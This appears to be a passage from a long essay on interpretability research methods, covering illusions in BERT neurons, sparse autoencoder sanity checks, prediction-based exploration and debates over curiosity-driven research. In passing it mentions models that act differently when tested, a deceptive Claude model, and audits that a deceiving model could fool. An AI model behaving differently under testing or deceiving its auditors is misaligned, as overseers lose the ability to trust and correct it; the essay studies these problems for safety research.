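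The team's history shows that long experience with a tool doesn't guarantee good guesses about it. Its members say that, while they were working on SAEs, they would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model against an abstract concept such as awareness of being tested. But by their account, a vector from one pair of contrasting prompts worked best in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also say that they, like most of their colleagues, are biased towards fancy, intellectually satisfying techniques. This suggests that researchers can feel confident well before their predictions are reliable. It isn't strong evidence against browsing, since the team had spent much of its time with SAEs improving a metric rather than browsing.

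### A BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

The main objection to learning from examples is that people find convincing patterns in examples selected for being alike, such as the texts in which a feature is strongest.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) came across the problem while studying BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They gave BERT more than 600,000 sentences, and it turned each one into a list of 768 numbers, one per neuron in its last layer. They then read the sentences that scored highest on particular neurons. In text from the website Quora, the sentences that scored highest on neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia passages, the highest-scoring sentences described historical events and opened with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people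 taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets were the strongest examples for a neuron. Others were the strongest for a random direction in BERT's activations, which nobody had any reason to think meaningful, and the rest were simply ten random sentences. The annotators didn't know which sets were random sentences. Two people judged each set, and both saw a pattern in the following share of cases:

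| Ten sentences selected by | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| A neuron | 80% (20 of 25) |
| A random direction | 82% (27 of 33) |
| Chance | 14% (4 of 29) |

The patterns in the strongest examples were evidently in the sentences themselves, since random sets of sentences rarely showed them. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern wasn't evidence that a neuron had learned the corresponding concept. Each neuron also showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

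This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, and each collection of text occupies its own region. Suppose each sentence had only two numbers. Quora questions about songs might lie around (5, 2), and Wikipedia sentences that open with a date might lie around (5, −2). If a neuron encoded only the first number, its top sentences would be about songs on Quora and would open with dates on Wikipedia, though the neuron represents neither songs nor dates. The annotators also imagined some of the patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

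Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as the activation of a BERT neuron rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in a single collection of text, and for about 2% in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. They did not conclude that all meaning in BERT is an illusion, but they advised testing every interpretation on several kinds of text.

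### Readable features in random networks

SAEs came later, and researchers hoped they would find more meaningful directions than single neurons. One way to check is to run the same procedure on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had another language model label the features. In some versions they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input), and in others they randomised these too.

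The researchers scored each label by testing whether a language model could use it to tell if the right words were marked in a text. For the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random networks largely overlapped. The scores differed more for small models. A control that assigned new random numbers to a word each time it occurred scored close to chance.

The random-network control helps explain the result. Even a random network starts from the same list of numbers for every occurrence of the word "papers" and passes it through the same layers. The activations at "papers" therefore resemble one another, and an SAE can find a direction for them. The structure the SAE finds comes from the text, as the detail in a saliency map comes from the photograph.

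Language models can also describe patterns that aren't there. One feature of a fully randomised network activated most strongly on "Stark", as in Starkville, Tony Stark and a lighting designer's firm, Stark Raving Solutions. The labelling model described the feature as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Natural language autoencoders pose a similar risk, since much of what they write is fluent but false.

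Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks, but not in the usual scores. They measured how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the activity that falls on token *i*. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random ones it tended to stay low, because most features responded to one token or a few. Only the trained networks had features that covered many different words and still matched their labels well.

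These results support part of what Olah and Jermyn say about single numbers, because reading the features reveals a difference that the average score doesn't show. They also show that beginners need to see a random network's features to learn the right lesson from browsing a trained one's. Without that comparison, they can't know how impressed to be by a feature for "security" in a trained network. Anyone's training could easily include an hour of browsing a random network.

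### Dictionaries with random parts

A more recent check randomises the SAE and leaves the language model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them, using some far more often than others. Four current SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

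Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, so training could change only which inputs activated each item. In another, they fixed what each item responded to, so training could change only its threshold and direction. In a less restricted version, the directions started at random values and could move only a limited distance.

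The comparison that Korznikov and colleagues put in their summary looks bad for SAEs:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when predicting an item's activity from its label | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy when detecting a concept with few items | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success at editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The closest matches come mostly from the softer version, however, and it is much less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At the limit, such a direction has the form

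*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *r* is the random starting direction and *u* is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose *u*. If it chooses a meaningful direction, *d* will have a similarity of 0.6 with that direction. A truly random direction in the activations of the Gemma model, which have 2,304 dimensions, would typically manage about 0.02. So the softer version had a lot of room to learn.

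The stricter versions usually did worse. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary SAE. When they fixed what the items responded to, only about 30% of the items had labels that scored above 0.7. At one setting, however, the SAE with entirely random directions matched the ordinary one at detecting concepts, with both scoring 0.70. With tens of thousands of items to choose from, some will line up with a concept by chance.

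Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence doesn't support a much broader conclusion. A researcher can still learn something by browsing a dictionary, but she can't rely on readable examples or a good average score to show that she has found the model's own concepts. The crippled versions also had items that looked abstract, including one for kindness and other good qualities in people.

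### Predictions about behaviour

Google DeepMind's remedy is to end an exploration with a prediction that isn't phrased purely in interpretability terms. A claim that an item "represents" something may depend on which examples the reader happened to see, whereas anybody can check a prediction that the model will start inventing facts. The team illustrates this with two student projects, whose histories it says it has simplified.

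Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found SAE latents that distinguished names the model could give facts about from names it couldn't. At that point they had only a pattern in examples, and the latents might instead have been separating common names from rare ones, or names in one type of text from names in another. The students hypothesised that the model internally represents whether it recognises someone, and that this representation affects how it answers.

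Suppose the model answers that it doesn't know where an invented footballer was born. If the hypothesis is right, activating the "known" item at his name should make the model name a birthplace, and activating the "unknown" item at a famous footballer's name should make it answer that it doesn't know. Steering produced both kinds of change. A reader imagining a pattern in the examples could not have caused these changes, and the same list of examples from a random network would not have led to them, because a random network doesn't answer questions.

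The experiment supports a narrower claim than the label implies. It shows that these items influence whether the model answers, but they might represent fame, or how often a name occurred in training. To distinguish these from knowledge about the person, the researchers would need cases such as an obscure person about whom the model can answer many questions correctly.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's project on reasoning models started from a measurement rather than a dictionary. For each token in the reasoning model's answers, they computed how much its prediction differed from that of the base model:

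KL = Σ *p*(*t*) ln [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)]

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability the reasoning model assigns to the next token *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the base model's probability for it. If both models give "the" 90% and "a" 10%, the result is 0. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" and "So" 50% each, while the base model gives them 2% and 98%, the result is about 1.27. The few large values drew the students' attention to "Wait".

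They hypothesized that the base model could already backtrack and that training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to do it. Timing is a skill because a model gets stuck if it backtracks too rarely and repeats the same steps if it backtracks too often.

The hybrid that tested this used the reasoning model as a classifier to identify when to backtrack, and a steering vector to push the base model to do so. Google DeepMind reports that the hybrid recovered "a substantial chunk" of the reasoning model's performance, but gives no figure.

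The natural number would be the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

share = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

If the base model solved 40% of a set of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would close 75% of the gap between the other two. Testing the claim about timing would still require a comparison with a hybrid that backtracked equally often but at random moments. If that hybrid solved 65%, most of the improvement would come from backtracking itself rather than its timing, and the claim would look much weaker. DeepMind's researchers also say that baselines matter for judging the hybrid's performance.

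The hybrid also doesn't show how much of the reasoning its classifier does. Deciding when to go back may require detecting that the last step was wrong, which is most of the difficulty in many problems. The result is consistent with the idea that reasoning training teaches timing, but only if "timing" includes detecting mistakes.

Both predictions were about behaviour, which protects them from the BERT illusion but less well from the problem that Korznikov and colleagues found. Their editing test also measured behaviour. They took the activations for "Paris", replaced the values of some dictionary items with those for "Tokyo", and checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. When they trained a filter to choose which items to replace, the partly random SAE did as well as the ordinary one. A researcher can therefore change the behaviour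 without showing that the model normally relies on the items she edited.

### Choosing the test after the insight

Google DeepMind accepts a task that the researcher chose to fit an insight she already had. Lindsey works in much the same way, exploring until a behaviour makes sense to him and then looking for a task. But statisticians have long warned against testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, because those data are bound to fit it.

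The size of a modern dictionary makes this worse. Take one with 73,728 items, the number that Korznikov and colleagues used for the Gemma model, and suppose that each item responds at random to half of all names. A researcher tries ten names, five that the model knows and five that it doesn't. Any given item has a 1 in 512 chance of separating them perfectly, in one direction or the other, so the expected number of perfect items is

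73,728 / 512 = 144

All 144 would look like discoveries but would be the result of chance. Real items don't behave like coin tosses, and most are inactive on most names, so the true number could be very different. In this example, testing the items on ten new names would solve the problem. Each of the 144 would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of separating the new names in the same direction as before, so on average only 0.14 of them would pass.

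Thinking of the task late does no harm in itself. The result is weaker evidence if the researcher already knows how the task will turn out, or if she tried many tasks before one worked. If she tries 20 tasks and each has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, she has a 64% chance of at least one success. DeepMind's rules limit how long a researcher can explore but don't require her to count her attempts.

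For a fresh test, she would have to write down her prediction before running it, including the result that would prove her wrong. She would also have to fix the item, the layer and the steering strength in advance, because otherwise she could keep adjusting them until she got the result she predicted. The examples would have to be new and preferably of a different kind, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. She would also need a control chosen from as many candidates. If she picked the best of a thousand items, she should compare it with the best of a thousand random directions, since a single random direction would be too easy to beat.

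The experiment on known and unknown names meets this standard fairly well. The students selected the items because they responded to names, which didn't guarantee that the items would change the model's answers. The test would have been stronger if the students had selected the items using footballers and then predicted the effect on cities or films. The hybrid was also a new experiment, though its designers had already seen the base model backtrack from "Wait" and could expect some success. The weak point is the phrase "substantial chunk". Unless the designers decided beforehand how much recovery would count, they might also have taken a hybrid that closed a fifth of the gap as confirmation of the hypothesis.

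Olah and Jermyn would answer that some patterns don't need any of this. Their signal of structure is meant for patterns no one predicted, and Hooke's drawing of cells would convince people no matter how he had come to make it. But ten sentences about songs are much simpler than a drawing of cells, and most claims about a single feature rest on a list of about ten examples.

New tests are also unusually quick to run in this field. A psychologist who wants new data has to recruit new people, while an interpretability researcher can usually generate a few hundred more conversations overnight. Ben noticed the pattern about jobs in the conversations where his vector had failed, so those conversations can't confirm it. He could write down today that removing the model's representation of the user's job will make the vector work in at least, say, 80% of new conversations that mention a job, and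 that removing a random direction will not. He could then check both predictions by tomorrow.

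## Whether important discoveries can be planned

Ben can have his answer by tomorrow because his question is small and he knows what would count as an answer. The best-known defences of curiosity concern discoveries large enough to change a whole field. They rest on three premises: the largest discoveries matter far more than typical ones, nobody could have foreseen their uses, and people who judge projects by foreseeable use will therefore turn down the projects that matter most.

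Ngo made what he called a provocative version of the argument in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then trying to predict it before they had invented the theory. Finally, he asked them to imagine the two men considering only plans they expected to work within ten years, which is roughly DeepMind's horizon.

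The argument for curiosity-driven research is much older than AI. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), the American educator Abraham Flexner argued that Maxwell and Hertz, who studied electromagnetic waves without a product in mind, deserved more credit for radio than Marconi, who built the apparatus. Flexner accepted that giving researchers this freedom would waste some money and support some cranks.

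The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that aiming at a distant discovery can be self-defeating. The steps towards it usually don't resemble it, so anyone who keeps only what looks like progress will miss them. They had earlier evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. One version of their program kept the controllers that brought the robot closest to the goal, measured in a straight line. The other ignored the goal and kept the controllers that brought the robot somewhere new. In a maze with dead ends that led close to the goal, the goal-driven version succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and the novelty-driven version in 39.

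The experiment shows that a bad measure of progress can be worse than none. It is weaker evidence about research in general, because a small maze has few places to finish, so a search for new ones soon reaches the goal, whereas the space of possible research projects is unbounded. A better measure, such as the length of the route through the maze to the goal, would also have led the robot out. DeepMind's advice to replace a proxy task that stops tracking the North Star is meant to find such a measure.

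### Spectacles and the telescope

*In Defense of Curiosity* makes the case with the history of glass. By 1600, the craftsmen of Murano, an island in Venice, were making glass fine enough for lenses and selling spectacles. Bau calls this "pragmatic glassmaking" and values it. He would be nearly blind without glasses, and he credits them with roughly doubling the working lives of the people who need them.

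In October 1608, the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo, then a professor of mathematics, heard about the device the following June, built his own and improved it. He took Venetian senators up a bell tower and showed them ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the instrument at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter and the shadows of craters on the Moon.

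Bau thinks interpretability is at a similar point. For thousands of years, human beings were the only clear example of rational thought. Now AI is another, and researchers can take it apart and inspect every calculation. Bau thinks that while they build useful tools, such as lie detectors for models, they should also ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if there is no practical reason to answer.

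The outline of the story is right, but the history doesn't support the claim that Galileo had no practical reason to look up. Navigators and calendar-makers relied on astronomy in 1609, as did physicians, who consulted horoscopes. Somebody was also going to try the telescope on the sky once it existed, and Thomas Harriot in England had drawn the Moon through one some months before Galileo did.

Galileo found uses for his discovery quickly, too. He named Jupiter's moons after the Medici family and obtained a post at their court. Within a few years he proposed that sailors use the moons' eclipses as a clock to work out their longitude. Nobody managed to observe the eclipses reliably from a moving ship, but surveyors later used them on land to correct maps.

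Davi, a reader of *In Defense of Curiosity*, raised a related objection. He disliked the picture of idle curiosity, because Galileo had long worked on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, adding that Copernicus had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth goes round the Sun, and said he didn't mean to recommend "idle random musings". Another reader, Dan, suggested that curiosity grows with the prospect of a definite answer. Before 1609, people could only speculate about what Jupiter was like, but the telescope then let them observe it.

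In the corrected story, Galileo had a major open question and used a new instrument to investigate it. His curiosity changed astronomy, but someone trying to prevent shipwrecks would have had little reason to take the same approach. The story is therefore good support for Bau's own aim of learning what thinking is, but it gives much less support to a safety researcher who wonders whether curiosity will serve her purpose.

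### Rare successes and forgotten failures

Google DeepMind's researchers accept that the first premise may be true. They say that basic science might have heavier tails, meaning that a few rare projects account for most of its value, and that strict time limits might sacrifice some of these. But heavy tails alone don't tell anyone what to work on. Suppose that a goal-driven project is worth 2 units and an ordinary curiosity-driven project is worth 1, but that a curiosity-driven project has a probability *p* of producing a breakthrough worth *V*. Curiosity is the better bet if

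(1 − *p*) + *pV* > 2, which means *p* > 1 / (*V* − 1)

If a breakthrough is worth 1,001 units, a curiosity-driven project is worth more on average than the goal-driven alternative only when *p*, its chance of producing a breakthrough, is above 1 in 1,000. The project is worth 3 units on average if *p* is 1 in 500 and 1.2 if *p* is 1 in 5,000, compared with 2 for the alternative. Experience is a poor guide to which value of *p* is right, because a field that finished 200 such projects would have a 67% chance of seeing no breakthrough at 1 in 500 and a 96% chance at 1 in 5,000.

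The calculation also overstates the case for curiosity-driven research because it assumes that goal-driven projects never produce breakthroughs. But Bell Labs developed the transistor in a programme to find a replacement for the vacuum tube.

We can't estimate *p* from stories about great scientists, because people remember the successes. Newton followed his curiosity into alchemy and the chronology of ancient kingdoms for decades, and anyone who cites his mechanics as evidence for curiosity-driven research should count those years too. The DeepMind researchers similarly write that persevering with great ideas is the easier part, and that the hard part is "figuring out which ideas are the great ones".

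The second premise is only partly true. Charles II founded the observatory at Greenwich in 1675 to help sailors find their longitude, twelve years before Newton published his *Principia*. A better theory of the Moon's motion therefore had an obvious use, although nobody could have predicted satellites. Darwin's theory is a better example of unforeseen usefulness, since no one in the 1830s could have guessed that it would help doctors understand drug-resistant bacteria. But one good enough use is sufficient to justify a project, even if the researcher doesn't foresee the others or the most important one. Ngo's point is strongest for ideas that nobody has had yet, because nobody can argue for the usefulness of a theory that doesn't exist.

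### How strict the selection is

How people select research for foreseeable use determines whether they screen out great discoveries. Under DeepMind's scheme, Newton could have explored first and then offered a prediction, such as the path of a comet, without explaining in advance how mechanics would change the world. Time limits would have been a greater problem for Darwin, who took about twenty years to get from his main idea to *On the Origin of Species* and spent eight of them studying barnacles.

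Google DeepMind's answer to this objection is more flexible than its two-week target suggests. Researchers can treat the limit as a time to check in, and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they decide to do so instead of drifting. They can also stay with a hard problem and give each new approach two weeks. Google DeepMind would allow longer for slow work, such as developing new network architectures. Elsewhere, though, it advises extending an exploration only once if no task has turned up. That is hard to reconcile with the more flexible advice, and researchers who follow the stricter rule will drop more projects.

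One commenter suggested exempting a researcher from needing a task if she could explain why one would be hard to find and why she expected further work to produce useful results. Darwin might have met this condition, which would at least require researchers to say what they are waiting for.

Selection can also shape a whole field without anyone intending it, and Yogesh fears that comparisons with baselines will have this effect. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a reason to worry about this. Text generation went from a niche topic to one that practically defines AI, and reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the hottest subject in the field, seemingly overnight, in 2022. Its author therefore hesitates to dismiss any area outright, because he might steer people away from something that turns out to matter. He recommends judging individual claims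 instead.

Researchers who refuse to choose projects by their foreseeable use still need another way to choose. Ngo relies largely on taste. Writing about his donations in *ricraz's Shortform*, he lists about $460,000 in grants and says he has moved away from funding things he thought the AI safety community as a whole should fund. He now prefers to bet on his own research taste as the best way to get outsized returns. This is consistent with his argument, but his taste is as hard to judge in advance as that of Lindsey's team.

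### Tracing innovations back to their origins

In the 1960s, American government agencies tried to replace such stories with counts. The Department of Defense wanted to know what it had gained from its heavy spending on research. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson published the results in *Project Hindsight* (1967). Teams of scientists and engineers compared 20 weapons systems with the systems they had replaced and looked for the advances that had made the difference. They found about 700, which they called events, and classified 91% as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, done without any need in mind, accounted for 0.3% of the total, or about two events.

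The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research, commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), published in 1968, traced the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. Of the roughly 340 important events it identified, about 70% came from research with no practical mission, 20% from mission-oriented research, and 10% from development.

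The two studies differ mainly in how far back they went. Project Hindsight mostly stopped at 1945, about twenty years before the newest systems. TRACES went back half a century or more and found that research without a mission was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. A study that goes back only twenty years will miss that peak. Sherwin and Isenson recognised that modern weapons depended on older physics, such as classical mechanics and electromagnetism, but their method did not count it.

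The choice of cases also affected the results. A new missile differs from the previous one by many small improvements, which engineers usually make on purpose. The innovations in TRACES were new kinds of product or instrument, and the science behind them went back further. Each study also reached the answer that suited its sponsor, though the methods explain this without any dishonesty.

Neither percentage measures the value of curiosity. Both studies weighted every event equally, so a better solder joint could count as much as a new theory. If the largest discoveries matter far more than typical ones, the share of events is a poor guide to the share of value. Both studies also started from successes, but estimating the return on undirected research requires knowing how much of it led nowhere.

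Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied a similar method to medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked physicians to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, such as open-heart surgery, and then identified 529 key articles that had made these advances possible. In 41% of the articles, the scientists had not been pursuing a clinical goal, which means that most of the key work did have a clinical purpose. The 41% figure is more believable than 0.3% or 70%, partly because the study covered a whole area of medicine. But the study has the same weakness of starting from successes, and it depends on two people's judgement about which articles were key.

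### Funding that tolerates failure

*Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) compared 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with several hundred scientists who had won distinguished early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants from the US National Institutes of Health. In the period studied, the institute appointed its investigators for five years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change direction. An ordinary grant paid for a project the scientist had described in advance, and was harder to renew after poor results.

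The Howard Hughes investigators published about 39% more papers than similar scientists in the comparison group, and nearly twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, as one would expect if freedom encourages people to take larger risks. The effect was greatest among the most cited papers, which matter most to the argument for curiosity.

However, the study was not a randomised trial. The Institute chose its investigators for their promise, and may have seen something that their publication records didn't show. It also funded them generously. Citations measure other scientists' interest, which is only loosely related to practical value. Above all, the economists compared funding terms, not motives, and a scientist with a definite medical goal could benefit from five secure years as much as one driven by curiosity.

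For interpretability, this is better evidence about how to treat failure than about how to choose subjects. A biologist whose grant runs out may lose her laboratory, but a researcher who follows DeepMind's advice loses only the current approach after two weeks and can then start another. The rule therefore need not discourage risky ideas, though it would if supervisors or funders began to count abandoned explorations against people.

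### Incremental progress

Shah's main objection to Ngo was that the "vast, vast majority of progress in the world" comes from what Ngo had called marginalist approaches, so anyone who thinks such approaches can succeed should lean towards them. He also wished Ngo had acknowledged that some people do expect these approaches to reduce risk substantially.

Ngo replied that "marginalist" had been a poor word because he had used it for two kinds of work. One no longer tries to make models better aligned and has its effect mainly through politics, such as demonstrations meant to alarm people. The other is engineering that does try to make models better aligned. Most of his examples had been political, whereas Shah was defending engineering. Ngo wanted more science that also aims to make models better aligned. For him, one sign of such science is that if it works, people will know in advance that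 it does.

He classed ambitious interpretability as science and pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering, but at risk of drifting into politics. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently when tested could help fix them, but it could also become a way to collect evidence to convince politicians and company leaders. Shah kept his claim but replaced "marginalist" with "engineering-type".

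Ngo and Shah could both be right about history. Most advances may be small and deliberate, as Project Hindsight found, while a few large ones account for much of the value. Small and large advances also depend on each other. Galileo's astronomy required him to do engineering, improving a spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification. The remaining disagreement between Ngo and Shah was mostly about whether engineering reliably makes AI safer.

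### Curiosity and dangerous technology

Wei Dai raised a different objection. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes him as a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency and for long-standing contributions to AI safety. He agreed with Ngo that open-ended curiosity often drives important science, and said it had driven his own work. But he asked whether curiosity had also "got humanity into its current mess", since it had been the main motive for AI progress until commercial incentives took over in recent years.

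If nobody can foresee the uses of a large discovery, some of those uses may be terrible. Dai was particularly concerned about illegible problems, crucial problems that hardly anyone has noticed. Safety researchers who follow their curiosity without enough strategy could do more harm than good by solving the visible problems and leaving the illegible ones untouched. He thought his own curiosity had been better aligned with what is good than most people's, through luck or some skill he didn't understand, but he still suspected that some of his interests, such as early cryptocurrency, had done net harm.

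Ngo answered that the harm came from a loss of curiosity. He said that AI researchers spent the field's first few decades trying to understand cognition, then set that aside with deep learning to optimise measurable performance. He admitted that it is easy to make history fit such a theory afterwards, but suggested a way to test it. If he was right, many researchers would have avoided deep learning because it didn't explain thinking. He suspected that they had, but he had not looked it up.

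Even if the check supported Ngo, it would not fully answer Dai. People can be curious about what a large network will do as well as how it works, and both kinds of curiosity have attracted people to the field. Interpretability also offers a small example of work on understanding models finding an unplanned use, within about a year, in making them more capable. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. They help a model that has read "Marie Curie" predict "Curie" the next time it reads "Marie". By the end of 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues were using tests based on this behaviour to find out what a rival type of language model lacked, and to improve it.

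Dai thinks that a fast-changing world requires people to reason explicitly about consequences rather than follow curiosity, because virtues such as curiosity are rules of thumb that people refined when they had more time to learn from mistakes. Ngo asked him for cases in which such reasoning had gone well. Dai listed several, including the game theory behind nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on policy, but said that really good examples were hard to find because humans are so bad at such reasoning. Ngo found economics the most convincing example and was unsure whether game theory had made nuclear war less likely. He also argued that if people are so bad at this reasoning, they should prefer strategies that require little of it.

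This is a fair point against long chains of reasoning about impact, but a weaker one against DeepMind's procedure, which requires a plausible link to a safety problem and then relies on experiments. Dai's objection is a reason to consider, before publishing a finding, how it could be misused. It doesn't favour goal-driven research, since a better steering method can also be used for harm.

### Use-inspired basic research

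Most of these arguments assume that research aims either at understanding or at use. The political scientist Donald Stokes disputed this in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He asked two separate questions about a piece of research, whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use inspire it:

| | Not inspired by use | Inspired by use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur on microbes) |
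| Does not seek it | Careful description of particular things | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison on electric light) |

Pasteur studied fermentation partly because manufacturers had trouble with spoiled alcohol, and his work helped to establish that microbes cause decay and disease. He was trying both to understand fermentation and to solve a practical problem. Comroe and Dripps found the same combination in the research behind the ten medical advances they studied, where a good part of the basic research was aimed at a disease.

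Interpretability has projects in three of the four boxes. Bau's question about what thinking is belongs with Bohr. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during an audit is closer to Edison, at least in its purpose. The study of what reasoning training teaches a model belongs with Pasteur, because it seeks a general explanation of systems that safety researchers worry about. Google DeepMind recommends this combination, in different terms, when it advises explorers to begin in a useful setting. It also reassures readers who care about scientific beauty that a puzzle such as why Claude Opus 4.5 is deceptive can be both beautiful and useful, though it admits that curiosity alone might not have led its researchers there.

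Ngo's clarification also leaves room for the combination. He thought that most of the safety methods Shah had defended, including chain-of-thought monitoring, could have a scientific version, and complained that people mostly pursue the engineering version. So a researcher can pursue a deep question within an important subject.

She still has to choose her next step. Stokes classified research by its aims, but two people who share Pasteur's aims can spend their weeks quite differently. When Ben finds that his steering vector fails in conversations about jobs, he may want both to understand the model and to stop it from flattering people. If the quickest fix would teach him nothing about the model, he has to decide which aim to put first that week.

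### From physics and medicine to interpretability

The historical studies concern fields with a lot of established theory. The weapons engineers studied in Project Hindsight could succeed without undirected science because physicists had already worked out mechanics and electromagnetism. Interpretability has no comparable body of theory, and its researchers still disagree about what a feature is. This is a reason to do more basic research in interpretability than Project Hindsight would suggest.

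The delays in TRACES count against research without a mission. If such research typically takes 20 to 30 years to produce useful results, most of what interpretability researchers start now will come too late for anyone who expects to need it within ten years. The delay may be much shorter in this field, because experiments run overnight and anyone can copy a method from a public repository. For induction heads it was about a year, but that is one case, and nobody seems to have traced the history of interpretability discoveries as TRACES traced that of the video recorder. Such a study would need researchers' notes as well as their papers, since the paper on the Assistant Axis reads as though the discovery was planned.

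The objects of study also last longer in the older sciences. Astronomers can still study the moons of Jupiter that Galileo observed, but the model that a curious researcher spends a year on may be out of use before anyone needs her findings. For people who expect future AI to differ greatly from today's language models, the DeepMind researchers suggest topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition. Olah's group was studying superposition years before most of today's safety tests existed, but hoped from early on that the work would help people interpret large models, which makes it closer to Pasteur's use-inspired research than to Bohr's pure research.

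## How each strategy is supposed to make AI safer

A finding about superposition can stay true for decades without making any model safer. Somebody first has to turn it into a tool, the tool has to reveal a real flaw, and a developer has to do something about the flaw. Such a chain of steps is a theory of impact. Suppose a chain has four steps, three with a 90% chance of working and one with a 30% chance, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have worked. The whole chain then works with a probability of

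0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.22

Making one of the likely steps certain raises the overall chance of success to 0.24, but doubling the chance of the unlikely step raises it to 0.44. It is therefore worth finding the least likely step, which differs between the strategies.

### Knowledge whose use is settled later

Curiosity-driven research is supposed to make AI safer by building up true findings about how networks work, so that when a safety problem turns up, somebody notices that an earlier finding helps to solve it. This last step is the weakest, because somebody has to remember the finding, it has to apply to the models in use at the time, and it has to work better than whatever people would have tried without it. Google DeepMind's team tries to strengthen this step by asking researchers doing exploratory work to keep in mind at least one fairly plausible way their work could help, even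 if they aren't confident in it.

Olah had more definite uses in mind when he led an interpretability group at OpenAI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* lists four. The first, which he thought most important, is that developers could audit a model before release and, if it had learned the wrong thing, throw it away and train another. This works only if the model isn't trying to deceive the tools.

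Engineers could also design models deliberately instead of trying things until a benchmark score rises. Olah expected this to change what they worry about. People who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood won't notice that structural calculations are missing until they have seen such calculations done. Developers could also give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, though this might teach the model to produce reasoning that only looks good. People could also train a model only to predict, then read what it had learned instead of letting it act. Olah doubted that such a "microscope" could compete with AI agents.

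Some of this became ordinary practice more than five years later. Olah's group was already working on ways to compare two models by their concepts, and Anthropic later used this kind of comparison to find some of the test-awareness features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The group also ran auditing games with image models before researchers ran similar games with language models. These are good examples of early research proving useful, but Olah had a use in mind for both ideas from the start, so they are weaker evidence for collecting knowledge with no use in mind.

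He also predicted how well the tools would work on stronger models. He had found that better image models had clearer concepts, and he expected this to continue until models reached roughly human ability. After that, he expected their concepts to stay sharp but become alien to people. Cammarata's recent estimates for neurons in language models would fit the first half of the prediction, if they hold up. If the second half is right, the tools would begin to fail at auditing the models that people most need to check.

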